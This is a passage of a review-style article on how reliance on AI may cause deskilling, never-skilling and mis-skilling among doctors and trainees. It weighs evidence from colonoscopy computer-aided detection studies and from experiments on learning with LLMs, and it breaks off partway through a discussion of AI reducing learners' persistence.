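# Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling: reliance on AI in medical training

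## What the three terms mean and how the harm is supposed to happen

Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling are three ways in which reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) might leave a doctor less able to practise medicine. Deskilling is losing a skill because AI now does the task. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a basic skill because AI did the task during training. Mis-skilling is learning, and keeping, a wrong habit or belief from AI errors or bias. The terms became widely known through *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, an August 2025 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). In it, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) warned that training with AI could produce doctors who are very efficient but worse than their predecessors at solving problems on their own.

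They worry most about large language models (LLMs), systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and can propose diagnoses. Doctors have adopted LLMs quickly. AInauten's *What happens when medical students rely on AI*, a summary of an opinion piece by Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran, reports that about two-thirds of US doctors actively use one product, OpenEvidence, for questions about puzzling symptoms, drug interactions and clinical guidelines. Learners use such tools too, and *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes them as "pocket tutors" that increasingly work without supervision from the school. Some schools have made AI part of the course. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that students at the University of Cincinnati do AI-based exercises from their first-year science classes through to their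 later hospital placements.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These worries are not evidence that skills have been lost. A survey like this also provides little evidence about never-skilling, because people are poor at noticing the absence of a skill they never had.

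### How doctors learn to reason

The skill most at risk is clinical reasoning, which means gathering findings, weighing possible diagnoses and choosing what to do for a patient. Lectures and textbooks supply the facts, but students learn to reason mostly by working through cases. A student takes the patient's history, examines the patient, commits to a short list of diagnoses and defends it to a senior doctor, who asks what is missing. The student then learns from the scan or blood test who was right. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, describes all of medical training as a gradual rise in difficulty and independence, in which students and residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) take on harder cases under supervision.

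Over many cases, learners build up illness scripts, which are mental pictures of who gets a disease, how it starts, and which findings distinguish it from similar diseases. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that a script for an unfamiliar illness may not form unless the doctor does the work of telling it apart from the alternatives. He draws on general research on learning, which has found that conditions that make learning more effortful can also make it last longer and carry over better to new problems. If that is right, a trainee's performance with help is a poor guide to what the trainee has learned, and much of the case for never-skilling depends on this.

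### One trainee and one patient

Suppose a resident sees a 60-year-old man with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. The common explanation is a heart attack, but a rarer one is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Confusing the two can kill the patient, because blood thinners that help in a heart attack can worsen bleeding from a tear. A doctor who thinks of dissection asks exactly how the pain began, compares the pulse and blood pressure in both arms, and orders a CT scan.

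In a case of deskilling, the resident learns all this properly and does it for some years. Then the hospital brings in an LLM that reads the notes and lists the likely diagnoses, including dissection whenever it belongs there, and she stops running through the possibilities herself. When the system goes down one night, she still knows what a dissection is, but she does not think to check both arms in time.

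In never-skilling, the same resident has had the LLM since her first week on the wards. She typed in the findings, it returned the right diagnosis, she ordered the right scan, and her supervisors saw a resident who got things right. She never had to work out how to tell a torn aorta from a blocked coronary artery. On the night the system is down, she can't do it because she never learned how, rather than because she has forgotten.

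Mis-skilling can cause harm even when the LLM is available. Suppose the LLM once told a trainee that equal pulses in both arms rule out an aortic dissection. This is false, because many patients with a dissection have equal pulses. But the answer was fluent and her patient that day turned out to have a heart attack instead, so she accepted the rule. She now applies it whether or not the LLM is running, and may teach it to her own students.

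In each version the man gets the wrong treatment, and an observer that night could not tell which of the three histories had led to it. But practice may be enough to restore a skill that has faded, while a doctor who never acquired it needs to be taught it. The doctor with the false rule has no reason to doubt it until a patient comes to harm. Greengrass writes that repeated reliance on AI may keep a script from forming, let an existing one decay, or fill it with errors. He adds that the danger may be greatest in ambiguous cases, because doctors get the most help with those.

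Papers define deskilling differently. Abdulnour and colleagues define it as the loss of previously acquired skills, whoever loses them. The *Nature Medicine* Perspective *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke and colleagues, 2026) sets out how never-skilling might happen. It ties deskilling to experienced clinicians who have long relied on AI, according to *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary that adopts its definitions. The difference affects how one reads a study of trainees. A resident who does badly without AI may have lost a skill or may never have had it, and only a test from before the AI was introduced can show which.

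### Where the words came from

"Deskilling" is by far the oldest of the three terms and comes from the sociology of work. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) described the splitting of skilled work into standardised tasks that need less expertise. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, reads Braverman as concerned above all with whether workers or management decide that a skill can go. Medical writers mostly leave that question aside. Nine of the 22 papers in the systematic review by Natali and colleagues define deskilling, and their definitions share only a reduction in existing skills after a technology is introduced. The papers differ on whether over-reliance on AI is a cause or a consequence of deskilling. It could easily be both, since a doctor who has lost confidence in a skill has more reason to rely on AI.

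The idea of deskilling also comes from research on automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when machines take over routine work, people keep the rare, hard cases but lose the practice that prepared them for those cases. The usual example is pilots who rely on autopilot. The effect does not depend on AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

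The terms for failing to learn a skill, as opposed to forgetting one, are newer and less settled. Natali and colleagues use "upskilling inhibition" to mean a reduction in people's chances to develop new or advanced skills. This is broader than never-skilling because it also covers a senior surgeon who never gets to learn a new technique.

Abdulnour and colleagues did not coin the three terms, and their review cites an earlier source for them. They had already written about the subject in a two-part report for the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which supports the education of health professionals. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* lists that report, in the journal *Academic Medicine*, under June 2025, two months before the review. Part of it is based on interviews with 22 people, including deans, company executives, residents and students. Boscardin and Gin (2025) presented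 the report to other educators in *Innovating Med Ed with AI*, and their slides listed deskilling, mis-skilling and never-skilling together among the challenges. Because the slides date from September 2025, after the report, they do not establish that the report itself used all three terms, and it remains unclear who first grouped them. By October, *The Lancet* had published nearly the same definitions in an article that HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) excerpts.

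### Which work to hand over

The NEJM review centres on cognitive off-loading, which means handing mental work to a tool to reduce the load on one's own memory and attention. Abdulnour and colleagues think this can help a learner when the work is rote. Working memory is small, and a student who does not have to use it to format a letter has more of it for the patient's puzzling fever. They think the trouble starts when learners off-load complex tasks such as clinical reasoning and decision making, because the tool then does the work that the learners are there to practise.

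They name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, as a risk alongside the three kinds of skill failure. Greengrass notes that doctors commonly show it by overlooking a problem because no alert appeared, or by giving up a correct judgement because the system advised something else. Unlike the skill failures, which develop over time, automation bias is an error about the current patient, and it can occur in a doctor whose skills are sound. It turns into mis-skilling if the doctor learns a lesson from the bad advice and keeps applying it.

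According to the review, LLMs make both more likely because their answers sound fluent and human while the process behind them stays hidden. A reader therefore has little basis for judging whether a given answer is reliable. Abdulnour and colleagues want doctors to be capable of what they call adaptive practice, the ability to move between efficient routine and slower, more inventive problem solving when the routine does not fit. Critical thinking makes this switch possible because it is how a doctor notices an assumption or a gap in knowledge. A trainee who has handed over the reasoning would have few chances to practise noticing either.

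The distinction between rote work and reasoning is sensible, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Greengrass agrees that some burdens, such as duplicated information, needless documentation and badly designed screens, teach nobody anything. But he also lists chores that are easy to mistake for these, such as picking out the important information, coping with interruptions and deciding where to direct attention. A doctor writing a summary for the next shift, for example, has to decide what is still uncertain about the patient, even though the task looks clerical and an LLM can do it in seconds. Greengrass warns that an automatic summary may drop the doubts and the discarded alternatives, so that a provisional diagnosis comes to be treated as settled. A consultant with twenty years' experience may lose little by delegating the summary, but a student may lose one of the better exercises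 of the day. Whether a task is rote seems to depend on who is doing it, and the NEJM review's rule gives no general way to tell.

### Competence that lasts only while the AI is on

Ke and colleagues expect never-skilling to happen mainly through three processes, according to Cottingham, who interviewed co-author Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. The first is a failure to acquire competence, because the AI supplies the answer and the student never has to develop the reasoning that leads to it. The second is poor calibration of trust, where the student cannot tell when to rely on an output and when to check it elsewhere. The third is what they call metacognitive erosion, where students become worse at monitoring their own thinking and no longer stop to ask how sure they are and why.

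These problems could reinforce one another. A resident who never learned to tell an aortic dissection from a heart attack has no independent way to check the LLM, so she can base her trust only on its tone or past record. If she seldom catches its errors, she also gets little practice in doubting either the LLM or herself. Greengrass describes a similar shift from cognitive to metacognitive off-loading, in which a doctor first relies on the machine for recall and ranking, and eventually for judging whether the reasoning is good enough.

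The result would be what Ke and colleagues call false proficiency, competence that appears only while AI is present. In *Never-Skilling*, Oakley (2026) considers never-skilling more insidious than ordinary deskilling because trainees with AI at hand can always look competent. Lenharo quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston as saying that programmers who show the same pattern are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". False proficiency would also defeat the normal safeguards of medical training. Supervisors judge residents by how they handle patients, and if residents do this with an LLM open, a good mark reflects the combined performance of resident and LLM. Supervisors need to know residents' unaided performance, meaning how well they do when AI is not available.

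All of this is a model of a risk, not a finding. Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, stresses in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking, and that the effect of AI on learning depends on how and when teachers introduce it. The model can be tested. If it is right, trainees who learned with AI that gives answers should do worse than their peers once the AI is off, even if they did as well or better with it on.

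The history of calculators is a reason to be less pessimistic. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* recalls the fear that they would ruin children's grasp of mathematics, which proved unfounded because schools adapted, protecting the core skills and moving their emphasis to higher-order reasoning. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the good outcome depended on schools changing what they did. A calculator also leaves the pupil to decide which sum to do, whereas an LLM can take over that decision as well.

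### Forgetting and never having known

Several writers think that never-skilling is the more serious danger. Keren and colleagues argue in a *JAMA* Viewpoint, *No Struggle, No Mastery* (2026), that a trainee who receives the answer before doing the reasoning may miss the practice that builds expertise. According to AInauten's summary, Bajaj and Sakran add that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason can regain the ability, but one who never learned may not be able to acquire it.

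This is an argument, not a research result, and the "may" in it matters. Nothing obvious prevents a forty-year-old doctor from learning to reason through chest pain, but there are practical obstacles. Residency gives a learner supervised cases, time, and permission to make mistakes in front of someone who will catch them, and a qualified doctor with a full clinic has little of any of these. False proficiency makes the problem worse, because a doctor who has always looked competent has no particular reason to go back and learn. Natali and colleagues also fear that a generation of clinicians will be less prepared to work without AI, and that generation would eventually supervise new trainees.

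People disagree about how much of this is happening. The evidence that practising doctors lose skill comes chiefly from studies of colonoscopy, and there is disagreement about how to interpret them. Whether trainees fail to learn, or learn the AI's errors, is a separate dispute, and the evidence comes largely from experiments with students and residents, some of whom have improved after working with AI. Even if the most pessimistic interpretation is right in both cases, it is still an open question whether the loss would matter if the AI is nearly always available and often better than the doctor.

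## Whether practising doctors lose skill: the colonoscopy studies

Most of the direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. This is because endoscopists, the doctors who do colonoscopies, have used AI in routine work for several years and have an accepted measure of each doctor's performance.

The AI in these studies is computer-aided detection (CADe). During a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, a growth on the lining. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. CADe can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to clean the bowel wall and look behind its folds. It also raises many false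 alarms. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite counts of 26 or 27 per colonoscopy, most of them brief. If using CADe weakens any of the doctor's skills, it is most likely to be the habit of searching the video for themselves.

The measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Removing adenomas prevents cancer. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death*, sorted doctors into five groups by ADR and counted the cancers that appeared in their patients after the colonoscopy. There were 9.8 per 10,000 person-years in the group with the lowest rates and 4.8 in the group with the highest. Each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. The link may be weaker for doctors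 whose ADR is already high. Healio (2025) reports a Polish study by Nastazja Pilonis and colleagues in which an improvement in a doctor's ADR was associated with fewer cancers only if the ADR had started below 26%.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) seems to help doctors find adenomas while it is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without. The dispute is about how doctors who have used CADe perform when it is off.

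### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced CADe at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before CADe was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using it on other days. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

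Before CADe was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients examined on days without it, or 22.4%. Adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres.

Per 1,000 patients, the doctors would have found an adenoma in 284 people before and 224 after, a difference of 60 (confidence interval 16 to 105). The effect on cancers is much less certain. Corley and colleagues observed a 3% higher cancer risk for each percentage point lower a doctor's detection rate was. If that also held when a doctor's own rate drops, a fall of six points would raise the risk by about 20%. At the rate in their middle group, 8 cancers per 10,000 person-years, that would mean one or two extra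 cancers among 1,000 patients followed for ten years. This assumes that the fall is real and lasts, and that none of these patients has a colonoscopy with AI.

It also assumes that the missed adenomas were as dangerous as the average one, which may not be true. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one. The total number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the confidence interval just included no change. These figures do not contradict the main result. There were only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, so the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half in their rate.

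### What else could explain it

The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones (a median of 59 against 62), more were men, and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more men and more sedation should have pushed the ADR up, and their adjustment changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and in 37% of cases the centres had not recorded the reason for the colonoscopy. Poland had also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. People who could safely wait may have been less likely to have adenomas. The study had no comparison centre without CADe, so it could not show how detection would have changed over the same winter anyway.

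Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suspects that overwork lowered the detection rate. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and tired or hurried doctors miss things. This is plausible, but the count leaves out the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

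Zhou makes the more damaging point that the study has no withdrawal times. Doctors who withdraw the colonoscope faster see less, so without those times nobody can tell whether the doctors had begun to hurry or had looked for as long as before and noticed less. The fall could also be regression to the mean. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that an unusually high starting rate could explain a drop like that.

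The ADR on the days with AI, 25.3%, is the hardest result to interpret. The same doctors had a higher ADR without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall on the days without AI was also unrelated to skill. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors had become worse at looking for adenomas and the AI made up for only some of the loss. The Polish data fit either explanation. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe, because the doctors in the comparison groups were already affected by using it. Zhou objects that one would first have to check, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI at all.

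In December 2025 the journal printed letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a reply printed with them, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and write that good clinical studies must now determine whether the effect is genuine. They offer no new data on workload or on the patients. Budzyń and Romańczyk had been bolder in comments to GI & Hepatology News, which The Hospitalist also carried, taking the size and consistency of the fall as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior". The more cautious reply better reflects the strength of the evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish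 how large or lasting the harm is.

### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had CADe, while they had it, and after it was removed. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. During the trial, they performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

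The researchers did not randomise anyone, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the AI cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed over time. They also used a different measure, taken from Norway's registry, which records the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm, judging the size by eye. This measure does not require waiting for laboratory results, but it leaves out small adenomas and counts some polyps that are not adenomas.

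| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while CADe was on, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). After it was removed, their polyp detection, as estimated by the statistical model, returned to about its starting level. The experienced doctors gained nothing from CADe and showed no clear loss afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither upskilling nor deskilling.

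That describes the data fairly, but the data can't rule out deskilling. Before CADe, the experienced doctors found a polyp in 304 colonoscopies and none in 771, which gives odds of 0.394. Multiplying by 0.76, the bottom of the confidence interval, gives 0.300, or a detection rate of about 23%. So the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and equally compatible with a rise to about 31%.

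The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside the Norwegian interval, but the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. Although the studies used different measures, a moderate loss of skill in both countries would fit the evidence. So would no loss in Norway and a Polish result inflated by the change in patients.

For the inexperienced doctors, the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Each doctor was meant to do at least 100 in every phase, but three of the seven did only 17, 25 and 14 in the last one, and those three had low detection rates from the start. The other four had a combined rate of 37.5% before CADe and 38.8% after it. The three went from 24.7% to 17.9%, but they did only 56 procedures in the last phase, so the drop could easily be luck. By then the inexperienced doctors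 also had well over a year of extra practice, so ordinary improvement could have masked some loss of skill.

Perhaps the experienced Norwegians never relied on CADe enough to lose skill. When Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, those late in their careers mostly distrusted the system, found its alerts distracting and chose to stop using it. But if experience protected the Norwegians in this way, it should also have protected the Polish doctors, who were just as much veterans.

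### Still using AI, or finished with it

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when each team measured. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and the experienced ones did their final-phase colonoscopies an average of about four months after those in the AI phase. If doctors get used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps, and lose that habit soon after they stop using it, the effect would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian trial.

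This reconciliation may be right, but nobody knows whether the skill of the doctors in the Norwegian trial ever declined, because the trial has no unaided colonoscopies from the months when CADe was in use.

Evidence from Japan also makes deskilling harder to accept. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms, so unaided colonoscopies continued alongside assisted ones, much as in Poland. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, matching patients seen with and without CADe. They tracked the doctors with a running total of hits and misses, which shows whether a doctor's detection rate is drifting above or below the expected rate. In procedures without CADe, doctors who started with an ADR of at least 25% kept improving, and those who started lower showed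 no significant change.

If using AI on some patients were enough to make doctors worse with the others, we would expect this study to show it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the study as the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill. It contrasts this result with the fall in the Polish study, which it wrongly describes as worst among less experienced doctors, though that study included none. "Robust" also overstates the evidence, since the editorial itself notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the CADe system on the research team. Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, and a dip lasting a few months might not show up in the trend.

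*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, points out another pattern in the Japanese data. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without CADe, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the rooms with it. The letter suggests that CADe draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Since the study did not randomise patients, those with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without CADe despite the matching. But if the letter is right, a doctor's ADR could stay the same while the doctor got worse at finding the most serious growths, and none of these studies is well suited to detecting that.

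### Lost skill or lowered vigilance

Even if the fall in the Polish study was real and AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They may have been able to recognise adenomas as well as before but searched less hard, because on other days they had AI to help them search. Osmani doubts that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards this kind of explanation. They suppose that people who over-rely on AI systems become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without them.

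An eye-tracking experiment suggests a possible mechanism for skill loss. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy the same 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe boxes and once without. The viewers' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm with the boxes and 249 cm without them. The researchers presume that the viewers were waiting for a box to appear. The viewers also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often with CADe, in a median of six videos compared with four without it.

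The experiment is weaker support for deskilling than its frequent citation suggests. The viewers found just as many polyps with the boxes as without, typically 16 of the 17. Troya and colleagues measured eye movements while CADe was on, so they did not test whether the gaze stays narrower in a colonoscopy without it, as it would have to if it explained the Polish result. Less eye movement is also not always worse. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of randomised trial data, links slow eye movements to finding more adenomas. But where the doctor looks does seem to matter. In a trial described in GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a system that guided doctors' eyes towards the edges of the screen raised the ADR to 53.3%, against 39.2% in the control group.

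Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. This is a reasonable account of what might happen over years, but there is little sign of it in the Polish data. Detection without AI fell, and the study measured nothing that could show whether doctors were using their attention better elsewhere.

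A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI may have lost skill or may have stopped concentrating. The patient is affected the same way, but the difference matters for the doctor because attention might return once the AI is gone for good, or even after a reminder, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without CADe, recording withdrawal times, and testing them unaided both during the AI periods and at intervals afterwards. If detection recovered within days, the problem was probably vigilance. If doctors searched for as long and as widely as before but still missed adenomas months later, that would be good evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, but neither their own study nor the Norwegian and Japanese ones had that design.

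## Whether trainees fail to learn, or learn errors

Unlike the endoscopists, a trainee learning something new has no earlier record to compare with. A test of never-skilling therefore has to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, with neither group using AI during the test.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out requirements for a good test of this kind in fact-checking, and they apply equally well to medicine. The test should use new cases, because people may remember the answers to old ones. It should come after a delay, because an effect that fades within the hour is not learning. What the comparison group did in the meantime also matters, because learners who used AI may do better than people who did not practise but worse than people who practised without help. On the wards, AI would replace some of a trainee's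 own practice, so practice without AI is the right comparison for never-skilling.

### Good marks with the AI on

Many studies of AI in medical training give trainees AI but never test them afterwards without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German students three written cases. All of them could search the web, and half could also use ChatGPT. The students with ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the other students and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone.

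This is good news for patients whose doctors use an LLM, but it doesn't show whether never-skilling occurred, because false proficiency would produce the same scores. The trial did not include a later test without ChatGPT. One finding was worrying. Before the students used ChatGPT, the more confident ones were more often right, but afterwards their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right.

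*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. Eight radiology residents in Italy scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They read 50 without AI, 50 with AI available at the press of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores already on the screen. With AI they made smaller errors and agreed more with one another. But nobody tested them without it afterwards, so the study shows how AI helped while they were using it, not whether their own skill improved. Savardi and colleagues describe the residents' ability to resist the AI when it was badly wrong as resilience to deskilling. That ability is useful, but a resident could have it and still be losing, or failing to gain, the skill of reading X-rays without AI.

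### Medical studies that switch it off

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) is the medical study that comes closest to the full test. The researchers randomly assigned 82 Saudi students to two versions of a one-hour class on judging the depth of tooth decay from X-rays. In one version, the teacher showed each X-ray both plain and with the AI's coloured markings, and in the other, only plain. A day later, 79 of the students took a test on new X-rays without AI. The group taught with AI averaged 27.7 out of 60, and the group taught without it averaged 27.4.

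On average, the students who learned with AI did no worse, though the confidence interval runs from about five points worse to five points better. The bigger problem is that neither group measurably improved on its score from a similar test four weeks before the class, when the two groups averaged 30.0 and 28.8. If an hour of ordinary teaching did not raise scores, the trial had little chance of detecting whether AI made the teaching less effective.

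In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (2025), Kalam, Masoud and colleagues randomly assigned 33 first-year Georgetown University students to answer ten questions with ChatGPT, with other online sources, or with the school's slides and textbooks. A week later, the students answered the same questions without help.

| Source used in the first quiz | Students | Score with the source | Score a week later, unaided |
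|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Other online sources | 12 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| School materials | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

The differences in the last column could easily be chance, and Kalam and colleagues accept that the trial was too small to show whether they are real. Both quizzes used the same questions, so the second may also have measured how well students remembered the ten answers. Scores fell as far among students who had searched the web as in the ChatGPT group, where they fell from 9.6 to 6.2. The fall therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT in particular creates false proficiency, since any open-book score overstates what a student knows without the book.

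Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result, from India, in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*. They enrolled 149 second-year medical students, who first studied aminoglycoside antibiotics from textbooks and, at least a month later, quinolone antibiotics with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. One month after each session, the students took a test without AI. The 99 who sat both tests averaged 15.5 out of 30 on the topic they had learned with AI and 7.8 on the topic they had learned from textbooks.

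That is a large difference, and a month is a reasonably long delay. But every student studied the same topics in the same order, so the difference could come from the drugs studied or from practice with the test format. The students had also had a lesson in how to question the AI, and nobody checked that they had avoided using it in the textbook session. Padmavathi and colleagues say that they have not shown that AI caused the improvement. Even if it did, the test mostly measured recall of facts about drugs, and a student could remember those well and still be unable to work out why a patient has a fever.

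Radiology has the longest record of teaching with AI, and its results are mixed. *Learning from the machine*, a 2023 French study by Chassagnon and colleagues, followed eight residents reading chest X-rays. According to the scoping review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, their accuracy rose from 81% to 86% with AI and returned to its starting level without it, much like the polyp detection of the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, describes two older trials with students. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays became better at finding fractures. In the other, students who trained with AI on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group.

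*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two more recent trials with encouraging results. In one, 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In the other, an 18-month trial on thyroid nodules, residents trained with AI became more accurate than residents with conventional training. The paper does not report whether the residents had AI during the tests, so the scores are not evidence for or against never-skilling.

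None of these studies found that learning with AI left trainees worse off. But in most of them AI was a teaching aid, used for an hour or for a set of practice cases. The warning about never-skilling is about residents who have an LLM do part of their reasoning every day for years. The medical evidence gives some reason to think that learning with AI can be harmless or even helpful, but very little information about what happens when AI does the trainee's work.

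### Answers or hints

Several experiments outside medicine come closer to that situation because participants could let the AI do the task. In the best known, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which they took without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), these students did not realise that they had learned less.

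Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints and guiding questions but withheld the solution. It removed most of the harm, which suggests that students learned less because GPT-4 let them skip the work, and that access to AI does little damage by itself. The success was modest, though, because students learned only about as much as they would have without AI.

Trattner reports that Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss in programming. Developers who were randomly given AI while learning an unfamiliar software library ended up understanding it less well. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to residency because these were adults learning a skill for work while also having to get a job done.

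Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. About half worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it would give the full answer if asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

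| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

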